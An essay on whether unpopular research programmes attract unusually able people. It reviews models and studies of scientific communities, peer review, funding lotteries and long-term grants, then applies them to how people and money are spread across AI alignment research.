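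In Zollman's model, researchers choose between two methods with slightly different success rates. In each round, every researcher uses the method she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. If early results for the better method are unlucky and everyone hears about them, everyone may switch to the worse one, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that researchers arranged in a ring, each hearing from only two neighbours, settled on the better method more often than researchers who all heard from one another.

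Stubbornness can also keep researchers from abandoning a good method after a run of poor results. Suppose two researchers both expect a method to work half the time. One is as confident as if she had seen 2 successes and 2 failures, and the other as if she had seen 50 of each. After 2 successes in 10 new trials, the less stubborn researcher's estimate falls to 29 percent, but the other's falls only to 47 percent. If both believe a rival method works 40 percent of the time, only the less stubborn one will switch.

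When Zollman made all the researchers very stubborn, the group in which everyone communicated did best. Stubborn researchers in a ring often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. He concluded that disagreement is useful for a while but harmful if it lasts. All the researchers in the model are equally able, so persistent people can help a field without being more talented. The neural-network pioneers who planned to stay for more than ten years may have helped in this way.

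The benefit of limiting communication depends heavily on the numbers used in the simulations. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reports results for different numbers from Zollman's, which had the two methods succeeding 50 and 50.1 percent of the time. With six researchers and a better method that worked 51 percent of the time, the ring's advantage was only about 2 percentage points, and at 53 percent it had effectively disappeared. With 100 researchers and Zollman's rates, groups in which everyone communicated chose correctly 99.1 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the ring, but they agreed in about 20 rounds, while the ring took almost 2,000.

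Rosenstock and colleagues found that collecting more data, or adding researchers, improved accuracy without slowing the group as much. They also describe a later model in which researchers sometimes try the method they think is worse. If researchers do this often enough, it is better for everyone to communicate. Temporary disagreement still helped after all these changes, although a field needs less of it when the better method is easy to recognise. A funder could therefore reasonably pay a few people to keep testing an unpopular idea, but has little reason to isolate them from other researchers.

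Gautheron's *Social dilemmas in science* describes a real example of limited communication in particle physics. Two experiments at CERN, ATLAS and CMS, have about 3,000 collaborators each and nearly identical goals, but they use different instruments and at times restrict communication with each other. This is expensive, but it makes it more likely that at least one design will work, and each team can check the other's discoveries. Both teams are popular and well funded, so a field can have independent groups without an unpopular programme.

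### Mavericks and followers

Weisberg and Muldoon published a model in 2009 that seemed to support unconventional researchers more directly. They represented a research topic as a landscape, where each location was an approach and its height was the importance of what scientists could learn from that approach. Simulated scientists moved across the landscape looking for peaks. Some were "followers", who preferred approaches that had already worked for others, and some were "mavericks", who avoided approaches that others had tried. The mavericks were much better at finding the peaks, and adding a few to a group of followers made the group more productive.

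Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, found errors in this work. They argued that deliberately looking for new approaches is not always the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown any benefit from dividing scientists into different types. Which strategy works best could depend on the landscape. Avoiding familiar ground helps if the best approaches are far from anything people have tried, but followers should find them sooner if they are small improvements on existing work.

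Johanna Thoma (2015) considered some of the original model's assumptions implausible. In her alternative model, scientists could learn about work further from their own and move to it. Groups that combined scientists who explored new areas with scientists who developed existing ones did better than groups of only one type, provided the scientists were not too inflexible. Pöyhönen (2017) extended the original model and found that a mixture of strategies helped only when the problem was difficult enough.

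The superiority of mavericks was therefore largely an artefact of one model, but there is a stronger case for combining explorers and followers on hard problems. In all of these models, mavericks are no abler than followers and explore more because the modeller gave them a different rule. Their success is therefore not evidence that unconventional scientists are unusually talented.

### Funding by merit, by lot or by both

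In the models so far, scientists choose their own work, but in practice many need a grant first. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that this has made science more conservative. Earlier professional scientists had to impress their colleagues with finished work, but applicants for project grants must persuade their colleagues before starting the work. In a survey that he cites, two-thirds of applicants to the US National Science Foundation agreed that the agency was unlikely to fund high-risk exploratory research. The survey is evidence of applicants' expectations rather than reviewers' decisions, but those expectations alone could lead people to propose safer projects.

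The philosopher Shahar Avin added a funding agency to the landscape model. Reviewers in his simulations could judge an approach only if it was close to one researchers had already explored. Avin compared funding the proposals that reviewers rated highest with funding proposals at random, and with a mixture of the two. On large landscapes, methods that included some random choice did significantly better than peer review alone, because they funded approaches that reviewers could not yet judge. This advantage depended on the size of the landscape, so his result is not a general argument for replacing peer review with a lottery.

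Suppose a funder receives 80 conventional and 20 unconventional proposals and can fund 20 of the 100. The two kinds are equally good on average, but reviewers mark unconventional proposals down by one standard deviation. Reviewers' scores are also only a rough guide to quality, with a correlation of 0.3.

| Method | Unconventional proposals funded | Average quality of all funded proposals |
|---|---|---|
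| Highest scores | About 1 | 0.4 standard deviations above average |
| Half by score, half by lot | 2 or 3 | 0.2 above average |
| Lottery | About 4 | Average |

The lottery removes the bias but makes no use of what reviewers know. In this example, the funder would do better to reserve four grants for the highest-rated unconventional proposals, which would keep the average quality at about 0.4. But the funder would need to know which proposals count as unconventional and how many deserve support. A lottery is more useful when nobody knows this, and several funders have since tried one.

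### When evaluators favour their own side

Experiments provide some evidence of the bias in that example. Stanford cites a 1977 study by Mahoney, in which referees gave higher ratings to a manuscript's methods and data when its conclusions agreed with their presumed views. In a 2000 study by Resch and colleagues, reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above equally strong studies of unorthodox ones.

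The economists George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat showed in 2018 how favouritism could keep a false theory dominant. In their model, scientists with permanent jobs decide which younger scientists will get them, and prefer candidates who share their theory. Evidence also counts, and it raises the chance that a candidate who supports the false theory will be rejected. Akerlof and Michaillat called the strength of this effect "power", by analogy with the power of a statistical test.

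A simplified version shows how the two forces compete. Suppose a candidate's chance of a permanent job is 50 percent if she supports the better theory and 40 percent if she supports the worse one, plus 0.4 percentage points for every 1 percent of permanent staff who agree with her. Suppose also that candidates split between the theories in the same proportions as the staff. If 30 percent of the staff support the better theory at the start, its candidates have a 62 percent chance and their rivals 68 percent, so the theory will gradually lose ground. If 40 percent support it at the start, its candidates have a 66 percent chance and their rivals 64 percent, so it will gradually win.

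In this example, the better theory grows only if it starts with more than 37.5 percent of the staff. If the evidence were worth 30 percentage points instead of 10, that threshold would fall to 12.5 percent, and if it were worth more than 40 points, the better theory would grow from any starting share. Akerlof and Michaillat's full model likewise implies that a field stuck with a false theory needs more power to escape. Their historical cases suggest that power is low either because there is little evidence or because evaluators are reluctant to use it.

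The early history of continental drift in the United States partly fits this model, since a few powerful geologists opposed drift and there was little decisive evidence until the 1950s. But in the model, a department controlled by a minority theory's supporters would protect that theory just as well if it were bad. In the simplified example, a funder who already knew which theory was better could help it by paying for enough jobs to take its supporters past the turning point. A funder who didn't know could still help by paying for better tests.

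## Experiments on what funding changes

The models of favouritism and of funding by lottery both assume that reviewers mark unconventional work down for reasons other than its quality. Ordinary grant records cannot show whether reviewers do this, because nobody knows how well the rejected projects would have turned out and agencies pick reviewers to suit each proposal. Better evidence comes from cases where chance, or an event unrelated to the research, changed who judged the work, who paid for it or who led the field.

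### How reviewers judge unfamiliar ideas

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned reviewers to proposals. They helped an American medical school run a competition for research ideas about diseases of the hormone system, which drew 150 short proposals, each by a single author. The school recruited 142 of its own researchers as reviewers, some of whom had never published on these diseases. Each scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them or what other reviewers thought.

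Reviewers gave lower scores to work close to their own. Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness by comparing the subject keywords of each proposal with those of the reviewer's papers. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant did. Proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, so we can be fairly sure that closeness caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists gave lower scores because they notice more flaws. Rivalry seems a less likely explanation, because the effect was much the same for junior and senior reviewers and did not jump when a proposal came very close to the reviewer's own subject.

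They also found a penalty for novelty, which they measured by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a medical paper. The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Nearly all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Among the other proposals, a little more novelty tended to raise the score.

This second finding is much less secure. Boudreau and colleagues could not assign novelty at random, so they had to adjust for differences in the applicants' publications and in the proposals. They had the necessary data for only 689 of their 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. With about 14 reviewers per proposal, that is about 50 proposals, and the most novel fifth may have been about ten. They also say they cannot entirely rule out that the most novel proposals were worse ideas.

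A novel proposal is also not the same as an unpopular one. A proposal to study neural networks in 2000 would have scored low on this measure of novelty, because its terms had already appeared together in thousands of papers. It might even have benefited from the lack of specialists to review it, if distant reviewers are more generous. But most computer scientists in 2000 had heard that neural networks were a dead end, whereas the medical reviewers probably had no prior opinion of most of the ideas they read.

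Reputation matters more when reviewers know whose work they are judging. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of the European Research Council that found a bias against applicants with a history of high-risk research. Most of the bias arose in the first round, when panel members had only a CV and a brief project description. This is closer to the situation of someone from an unpopular programme, although applicants with risky records may have differed from the rest in other ways.

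Panels may also know less about such a programme. The economist Danielle Li studied panels at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and found that they were more likely to fund proposals that cited a panel member's work. Their decisions on those proposals also matched later citations more closely. So if nobody from a programme sits on the panel, its proposals may get both less support and a less informed assessment.

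If reviewers hold novel proposals to a higher standard, the novel proposals they fund should do better than other funded work. In *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) linked 8,715 education grants from the US National Science Foundation to the recipients' papers. They found only a weak and uneven relation between a proposal's novelty and later publications and citations. This rough check gives no clear sign of a higher standard, though unusual work can be slow to attract citations.

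### Partial lotteries and golden tickets

Reviewers disagree so much that a funding decision depends partly on who reads the proposal. At the medical school, differences between proposals explained only 26 percent of the variation in scores, and differences in reviewers' generosity explained another 19 percent. Schweiger and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers can separate sound proposals from flawed ones but struggle to rank the best. The best rejected applicants do about as well on citation measures as the successful ones.

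This is the main argument for a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the winners are drawn at random from the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. The Swiss National Science Foundation began drawing lots in 2021 for proposals that its panels could not rank against each other. The British Academy started a trial for small grants in 2022 and reported that applications rose and that more awards went to researchers from minority ethnic backgrounds.

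Applicants seem willing to accept a lottery in some circumstances. In a survey of Explorer Grant applicants that Lucy Liu and colleagues reported in 2020, 63 percent of respondents thought random selection acceptable for that scheme, but only 40 percent favoured it for other grants. These results are about fairness and who applies, so they provide little evidence on whether lotteries lead to more original research.

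A partial lottery can help an unpopular programme only if its proposals reach the draw. If most of the bias arises in the first round, as it does at the European Research Council, a lottery in the second round will leave most of it in place. A lottery also saves little time unless the funder asks for shorter proposals. Schweiger and colleagues report that a proposal takes 25 to 50 days to write and that 10 to 25 percent succeed, so applicants spend between 100 and 500 days per funded project.

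A golden ticket allows one reviewer to fund a proposal that the others would reject. The Villum Foundation in Denmark has used this method in its Villum Experiment programme, where reviewers do not know the applicants' names. Suppose 10 percent of qualified reviewers think an unpopular idea is excellent and the rest think it is poor. If five reviewers read the proposal, the chance that a majority will support it is less than 1 percent, but the chance that at least one will is 41 percent. The chance of funding would be lower than 41 percent, because a reviewer with one ticket might prefer to use it on another proposal.

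Golden tickets also limit the influence of the most critical reviewer. In the experiments in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, reviewers scored anonymous proposals, saw other reviewers' scores and could then revise their own. They lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Discussion among reviewers may therefore hurt a proposal that divides opinion, even if its supporters know the subject best.

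The same calculation applies to a bad idea with 10 percent support. Cold fusion had a Nobel laureate willing to defend it, and one such reviewer with a golden ticket would have been enough to fund it. So golden tickets seem best suited to small grants for early tests of ideas. To find out whether they also lead to better research, a funder could randomly assign proposals to ordinary panels or to reviewers with golden tickets, and follow both groups for several years.

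### Longer and more forgiving grants

Better selection might achieve little if the grants discourage risk. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two ways of paying for biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, appoints scientists for several years and lets them change projects freely. It is lenient at the first review, and anyone it drops gets two more years of reduced support. NIH project grants are usually shorter, fund work the applicant described in advance, and depend heavily on results for renewal.

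Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied mainly on the NIH. They gave more weight to the prize-winners whose earlier records most resembled those of the HHMI scientists. After their appointments, the HHMI scientists published an estimated 39 percent more papers than they would have otherwise, and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. Their subjects also changed more than those of the prize-winners.

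The researchers HHMI funded also had more failures, publishing 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues took this as a sign that HHMI had done more than pick rising stars, because rising stars should not have started to fail more often.

But the extra failures may come mainly from the extra papers. If total output rose by 39 percent and failures by 35 percent, failures made up about the same share of the total as before. The share of papers in the top 1 percent rose by about 40 percent. A group of very productive people whose careers were rising could produce both the extra failures and the larger share of top papers without taking more risks. The change in their research topics is better evidence that they explored more.

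The larger difficulty is that HHMI deliberately looks for exceptional people. Its judges could consider letters, interviews and unpublished work, none of which appears in a publication record. If they were good at spotting promise, the scientists they chose would have outperformed the prize-winners on any kind of grant. HHMI also provides generous funding and prestige, so even if the two groups were perfectly matched on ability, we could not tell how much its tolerance of failure contributed to the difference in their results.

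Gaps in funding may do harm even when the terms are good. Tham (2020) studied laboratories whose NIH grant renewals were delayed. In the two years around the delay, these laboratories cut monthly spending by more than 20 percent on average and by more than 90 percent at the lowest point. Most of the cut came from payments to staff, and laboratories with other grants cut less.

An unpopular programme often has only one or two funders, so it would be especially exposed to such delays. If a group of 12 loses three trained people, it may also lose techniques that nobody else in the field knows. This is a practical reason for arrangements such as CIFAR's five-year terms, whether or not the members are unusually able.

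### The price of changing direction

A funder can also advertise money for a chosen topic in the hope of attracting good people. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to draw scientists to a topic. Myers compared 453 NIH calls for research on particular subjects with the earlier work of scientists who might apply. The calls varied widely in how much money they offered and how close they were to a given scientist's usual topics, so Myers could estimate how much more money scientists needed to move further from those topics.

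To shift a scientist's topic by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small difference, a funder would have to offer four times as much money, or about $1 million more a year. This estimate comes from the abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). A chart published by the American Economic Association also shows that similarity to a scientist's previous work influenced the decision to apply much more than money did.

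These were established scientists with laboratories, staff and reputations in their existing subjects. Students have much less to give up. If a doctoral student costs $80,000 a year, the same $1 million would support 12 of them. Funding students might be the cheaper way to build a programme, as long as somebody is available to supervise them.

Myers also found that more productive scientists may be the ones who pursue these targeted grants, and that their higher productivity may more than offset the extra cost of redirecting them. This is the closest any of these studies comes to the question of talent. In the selection model's terms, the NIH raised the rewards for moving, and the scientists who responded seem to have been better than average by conventional standards.

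But a topic is hardly unpopular when the main funder has just advertised it. A scientist who answers an NIH call gets money and a sign of official approval, and can expect colleagues to answer it too, whereas someone who joins a programme that most of her field thinks mistaken may get only the money. Productive scientists may also apply more often because they have larger laboratories and more help writing proposals.

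Some applicants will already have been moving towards the topic, and others will describe their existing work in new terms. In either case, the funder pays for a change it did not cause. The funder can reduce this waste by looking at what applicants worked on in the years before the call for proposals.

### What happens after a star dies

Researchers may also stay out of a subject because of the person who dominates it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested Planck's remark that new ideas win out when their opponents die. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still active in research. The deaths had little to do with the state of the research, especially the 41 percent that were sudden.

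For each star, Azoulay and colleagues used software to find papers on the same subjects as the star's recent work. This gave them 3,076 small subfields that had lost a star, which they compared with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive. The two groups had developed similarly before the deaths.

Afterwards, the star's former collaborators published about 21 percent fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published about 9 percent more. Since collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, the total did not fall. For every 100 papers that would otherwise have appeared, collaborators wrote about 9 instead of 11, and everyone else wrote about 97 instead of 89.

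The extra papers were also unusually influential.

| Citation rank among medical papers from the same year | Change in papers by people who had never worked with the star |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and did not generally overturn what the star had established.

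The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling grants, since only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH grant panel in the five years before they died. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leader in the field. Fewer outsiders came in where the star's collaborators formed a close group or held positions with influence over funding and publication. This is only a correlation, and those subfields may have differed in other ways.

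A brilliant founder may attract students and collaborators to a programme but discourage independent researchers who would have brought different methods. A funder could respond by supporting a second group, with its own leader, to work on the same problem.

The effect of losing a leader probably depends on whether outsiders want to enter the field. Biomedical subfields with a famous leader had money, journals and many qualified researchers in neighbouring fields. When Frank Rosenblatt died in 1971, outsiders did not arrive in large numbers to revive the perceptron, because few people wanted to work on it. So a leader's death may let newcomers into a popular subject but nearly end research on an unpopular one.

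### Using these results in a young field

Almost all of this evidence comes from American biomedicine, where researchers work in many small subfields and an agency can usually find several qualified people to judge a proposal. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their findings on star scientists may not hold in subjects organised differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small, or particle physics, where they are enormous. In a young field such as AI alignment, the only specialists in a small research agenda may be the people working on it and their critics.

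The medical school experiment still suggests that a funder should be careful when comparing scores from different reviewers. If specialists review one agenda's proposals and generalists review another's, the first agenda's proposals could score a point lower even if the two sets are equally good. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the 150 proposals by the closest expert's score instead of the average, the typical proposal moved by about 32 places. A funder can partly correct for this by having every reviewer score some proposals from each agenda and comparing each score only with others from the same reviewer.

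The case for long and secure grants also seems likely to apply to AI alignment, at least for people a funder already considers able. It is weaker for people with no record, since the HHMI scientists had all passed a demanding selection. Myers's price estimate is probably too high for a young field, where many recruits are students and fewer people have a laboratory to redirect.

None of these studies measures whether grants attract able people to unpopular programmes. Boudreau and colleagues studied proposals without considering who might have chosen not to submit one, and the HHMI comparison begins after the scientists had won their appointments. Myers comes closest, but it studied topics that the NIH had chosen to promote.

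A funder could test whether unpopular agendas attract abler applicants by offering fellowships for an unpopular agenda at some randomly chosen universities and for a popular one at others, with the same pay and length. It could then compare the applicants' earlier grades and publications. If 20 percent of applicants for the unpopular agenda were highly able, compared with 10 percent for the popular one, the funder would need about 200 applicants in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and more if applicants from the same university tended to be alike. An agenda with 15 full-time staff is unlikely to attract that many applicants at once, so the funder would probably have to combine results from several agendas.

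## Where people and money are in alignment research

AI alignment was itself an unpopular programme until a few years ago, so its growth is another test of whether such programmes attract unusually able people. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics used to dismiss it as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies language models at Harvard, compared their attitude to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. By late 2025 she was calling alignment a "super, super hot topic" that had no trouble attracting students.

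### The first alignment researchers and the later ones

Alignment research grew up largely outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) around 2000, and many of today's leading researchers say that his writings, including a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, helped bring them into the field. A few established academics, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, brought the subject to a wider audience. Russell founded a research centre on it at Berkeley in 2016.

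Some people who joined the field in the 2010s were clearly very able. *What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, covers several of them. Paul Christiano was doing significant alignment research by 2013, and later argued that companies might reach human-level AI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Dario Amodei was the lead author of an early paper on practical safety problems, led the scaling up of GPT-3 at OpenAI, and later co-founded Anthropic. Christiano, Amodei and others also helped develop a method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, which OpenAI used in ChatGPT.

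This is an impressive record for a fringe subject, but it has the same weakness as the list of Hinton's Canadian colleagues. These researchers are famous partly because language models succeeded, and no list seems to exist of everyone who took up alignment in 2013. Some of these researchers also gave up very little to work on alignment, because in the 2010s DeepMind and similar companies offered them more resources, research time and prestige than universities could.

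*What just happened?* mainly complains that researchers who cared about alignment did much to speed up AI development and told themselves this was good for safety. Christiano disputes part of this. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect without the training method he worked on. If the complaint is right, alignment did attract able people, but commercial AI got much of the benefit. The essay also describes the early alignment researchers as unusually earnest about their effect on the world. Like the neural-network pioneers' answers in the 1990 survey, this concerns motives, and earnest people are not necessarily more able than others.

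Later entrants faced much stiffer competition. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and by late 2025 it was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Such competition can raise the ability of those admitted even if the average applicant is no better than before. Suppose a programme used to admit 30 percent of applicants and now admits 4 percent, and that its selectors' judgements correlate at 0.3 with ability. The people it admitted would have been about 0.35 standard deviations above the average applicant before, and would be about 0.65 above now. The earlier applicants would have to have been 0.3 standard deviations more able on average for the two admitted groups to be equally able.

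### Counting people by agenda

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is one of the broadest recent counts of people in the field. It lists more than 500 full-time staff working on iterative alignment, its term for improving a model's behaviour by adjusting it in response to its outputs. Most large AI companies do this before releasing a model. The review lists only 10 to 50 people working on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge or abilities from a trained model.

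People disagree about whether the 500 should count. Nguyen and Barnett (2026) argue in *PSA* that almost nobody works on alignment in the ambitious sense. They say much of the AI safety community does indirect work, such as testing what models can do, assessing risks, shaping policy, or preventing models from causing harm even if they are misaligned. They acknowledge that making current models behave well might help with the larger problem. They don't work on alignment themselves, and don't necessarily think others are making a mistake by not working on it.

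Other classifications give different results. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor estimates that about half of the technical research at MATS is basic research, including the kind of model testing that Nguyen and Barnett consider indirect. A project could therefore count as basic alignment research in one tally and be left out of another.

A count of training projects better shows where newcomers are going. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collected the projects that four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) list publicly and sorted them by theme. Garg treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. But a list of projects mainly measures what mentors want to supervise. It counts a project with one student the same as one with five, and leaves out everyone who has finished training.

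Manifund's *Trace* is a database of AI safety grants from public sources. Databases like this are useful for finding out which agendas donors support, but they don't cover what companies spend on their own researchers and computers.

Work inside companies is the largest gap in all of these counts. Arb Research counts company teams, and estimates that safety staff make up less than 5 percent of employees at each of the five large companies it compares. But it uses only public information, and companies do not publish everything. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before release, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to start.

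Grant databases leave out researchers employed by companies, which makes unpopular agendas look larger than they are. Suppose 500 people work on a popular agenda inside companies, while donors pay for 70 more people on the same agenda and 30 on an unpopular one. The unpopular agenda would have 30 percent of the people in a grant database but 5 percent of the people in the field.

The review is also biased against the newest ideas. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and says the review mostly captures problems on which people can already write papers. Someone who has spent a year working out how to state a problem may not appear in it at all.

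### The $160 million bet on theory

Few people work on alignment theory, but by 2026 the field no longer lacked money. In July 2026 the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made its largest AI safety grant ever to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's early alignment work. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and another $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs.

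Resolution plans to combine mathematical theory with careful experiments, and to have AI systems do part of the theoretical work. It aims to become more confident that advanced AI is aligned, or to find obstacles that explain why alignment is hard. It gives two reasons for starting now: AI systems can already make real progress on theory, and theorists have more ways to check their results than researchers trying to raise a test score.

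A computer can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, for example, so researchers could safely use an AI-written proof. But a correct proof may rest on assumptions that real AI systems do not satisfy, or use a definition of alignment that leaves out what people care about. Humans will still have to judge whether the assumptions and the definition are right, and Resolution's experiments may help them.

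The grant is nearly as large as the $168 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a total of $351 million for 2025 and a forecast of more than $1 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also decide faster, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This has some of the advantages of a golden ticket, because a researcher with an idea that most of the field dislikes needs to persuade only two people.

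Coefficient Giving also gave Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. If this institute and Resolution recruit exceptional people, that will not be evidence that unpopularity attracted them. Resolution pays well above academic and nonprofit levels and offers plenty of computing power and many colleagues, while neural-network researchers in the 1970s could expect none of these.

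Other sources of money for work outside the companies are smaller.

- UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports total funding of £27 million for the Alignment Project, an international programme that the British government's AI Security Institute set up.
- OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for the same programme, to support independent research, including conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading companies.
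- The nonprofit FAR.AI obtained more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and several others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).
- The donor who wrote *Why I funded PIBBSS* gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, which mainly supports exploratory research with a low chance of success. It would take 6,400 grants of that size to match Resolution's.

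Future funding depends heavily on what AI companies are worth. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. If 1 percent of the money went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

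Resolution hopes to raise some of this money too, though its present grant does not depend on the listings. If the companies' value fell sharply, many new donors would have less to give at the same time. Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies might also be slow to support research that could show that those companies' products are unsafe, although OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is weak evidence against this.

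A shortage of people may now be more serious than a shortage of money. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical grants at Coefficient Giving, said before the recent expansion that the foundation had too few grantmakers and had found surprisingly few excellent proposals ready to fund. In 2026 Coefficient Giving said that its work was still limited mainly by staff time, and that the field had more promising projects than people to carry them out.

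### Wentworth's case that the field rewards easy problems

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks most people in the field are working on the wrong problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he explains how this could happen even if everyone means well.

He imagines two new researchers. Alice works on making an AI system reveal what it knows, even when someone could have tampered with the sensors people would use to check its answers. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge find the right answer. A few months later, Alice understands why her problem is so hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep supporting him. If this happens often enough, most of the field will end up working on problems like Bob's, whether or not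 those problems matter.

Wentworth thinks many researchers also turn away from the hard part of a problem within seconds of noticing it, then find a reason to work on something easier, such as the hope that future AI systems will solve the rest. He suggests AI companies have a similar bias towards theories of alignment that let them keep building more powerful systems.

He thinks progress on the hard problems takes roughly the intelligence and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. He faults the field for recruiting through student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. These clubs brought in what he calls "pretty standard STEM majors from pretty standard schools". He wants the field to recruit physicists and people with similar skills instead, and to let them form a mostly separate community.

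If Wentworth is right, hard agendas could end up with a high share of able people without attracting an unusually high share to begin with. Suppose 100 people try a hard problem and only five are capable of making progress. If one of those five and 85 of the others leave, four able people and ten others remain, so the share of able people rises from 5 to 29 percent. But this depends on whether able people can show funders that they are making progress. If four of the five left instead of one, for lack of support, the share would rise to only 9 percent. In both cases, most of those who stay wrongly think they are making progress.

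Wentworth gives no measurements to support his account. His evidence about physicists is mainly his own experience, including his impression of participants at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. Seeing a way to attack a problem is also much easier than solving it. Geoffrey Chew, for example, saw ways forward for the S-matrix for decades without reaching a solution.

Researchers who work on easier problems have a serious reply. Nguyen and Barnett describe many of them as trying to align the next generation of models well enough that those models can help align their successors. Bob's small results are part of the solution if this works. But if it fails at some point, perhaps because a model learns to hide its faults, the field will need the research that Alice abandoned. Wentworth accepts that his selection argument would hold even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

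Some of his premises have also changed since 2024. MATS has become far more selective, and Resolution's grant suggests that at least one large funder will now pay for difficult theory. AI systems can do some of the mathematics that he thought only a few people could do. The proposed separate community would also risk a problem that Transformer describes in the existing one, where researchers and funders in a few cities know each other so well that they may mistake groupthink for truth.

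### Braun and Shlegeris on ambitious research

A similar disagreement arose in May 2026, when Dan Braun, who works on interpretability, wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026) that he wished the typical AI safety researcher would tackle more ambitious problems. He wrote that jobs and funding are biased against ambition, and thanked people who had taken risks on ambitious directions that had not worked out. He had planned to list their work, which would have helped to correct for survivorship bias, but gave up because he became uncomfortable deciding what to include.

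Buck Shlegeris, who leads the nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that it depended on which ambitious work Braun meant. He was glad people had pursued the agenda of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of why neural networks behave as they do. But he thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations, had probably been bad for the field, because the people working on it could have done something more useful. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse, and wished people had described their progress more carefully.

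Braun then distinguished people who give up money and recognition for work they think is valuable, whether ambitious or incremental, from people who try to solve fundamental problems. His post had combined the two groups. He said the ambitious work he values includes some interpretability research, the theory of deep learning, agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems) and Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI. He noted that all of these directions have some funding, but guessed that Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much doing less ambitious safety research at a leading AI company.

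This is only a guess about one person, but it bears on who joins these agendas. People give up a company salary by working elsewhere only if an AI company would hire them. If the companies judge ability well, the ablest people give up the most money, which would tend to steer them away from unpopular agendas. Those who join anyway must care a great deal about the work, as Byrnes presumably does, or have doubts about the companies.

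Braun was less sure about grants than about jobs. He thought ambitious proposals are hard to judge in any science because they often lack short-term milestones, and that Coefficient Giving seemed to be trying to overcome this. He said top interpretability researchers could advise on many more funding proposals than funders ask them about. Consulting them more often might make ambitious proposals easier to judge.

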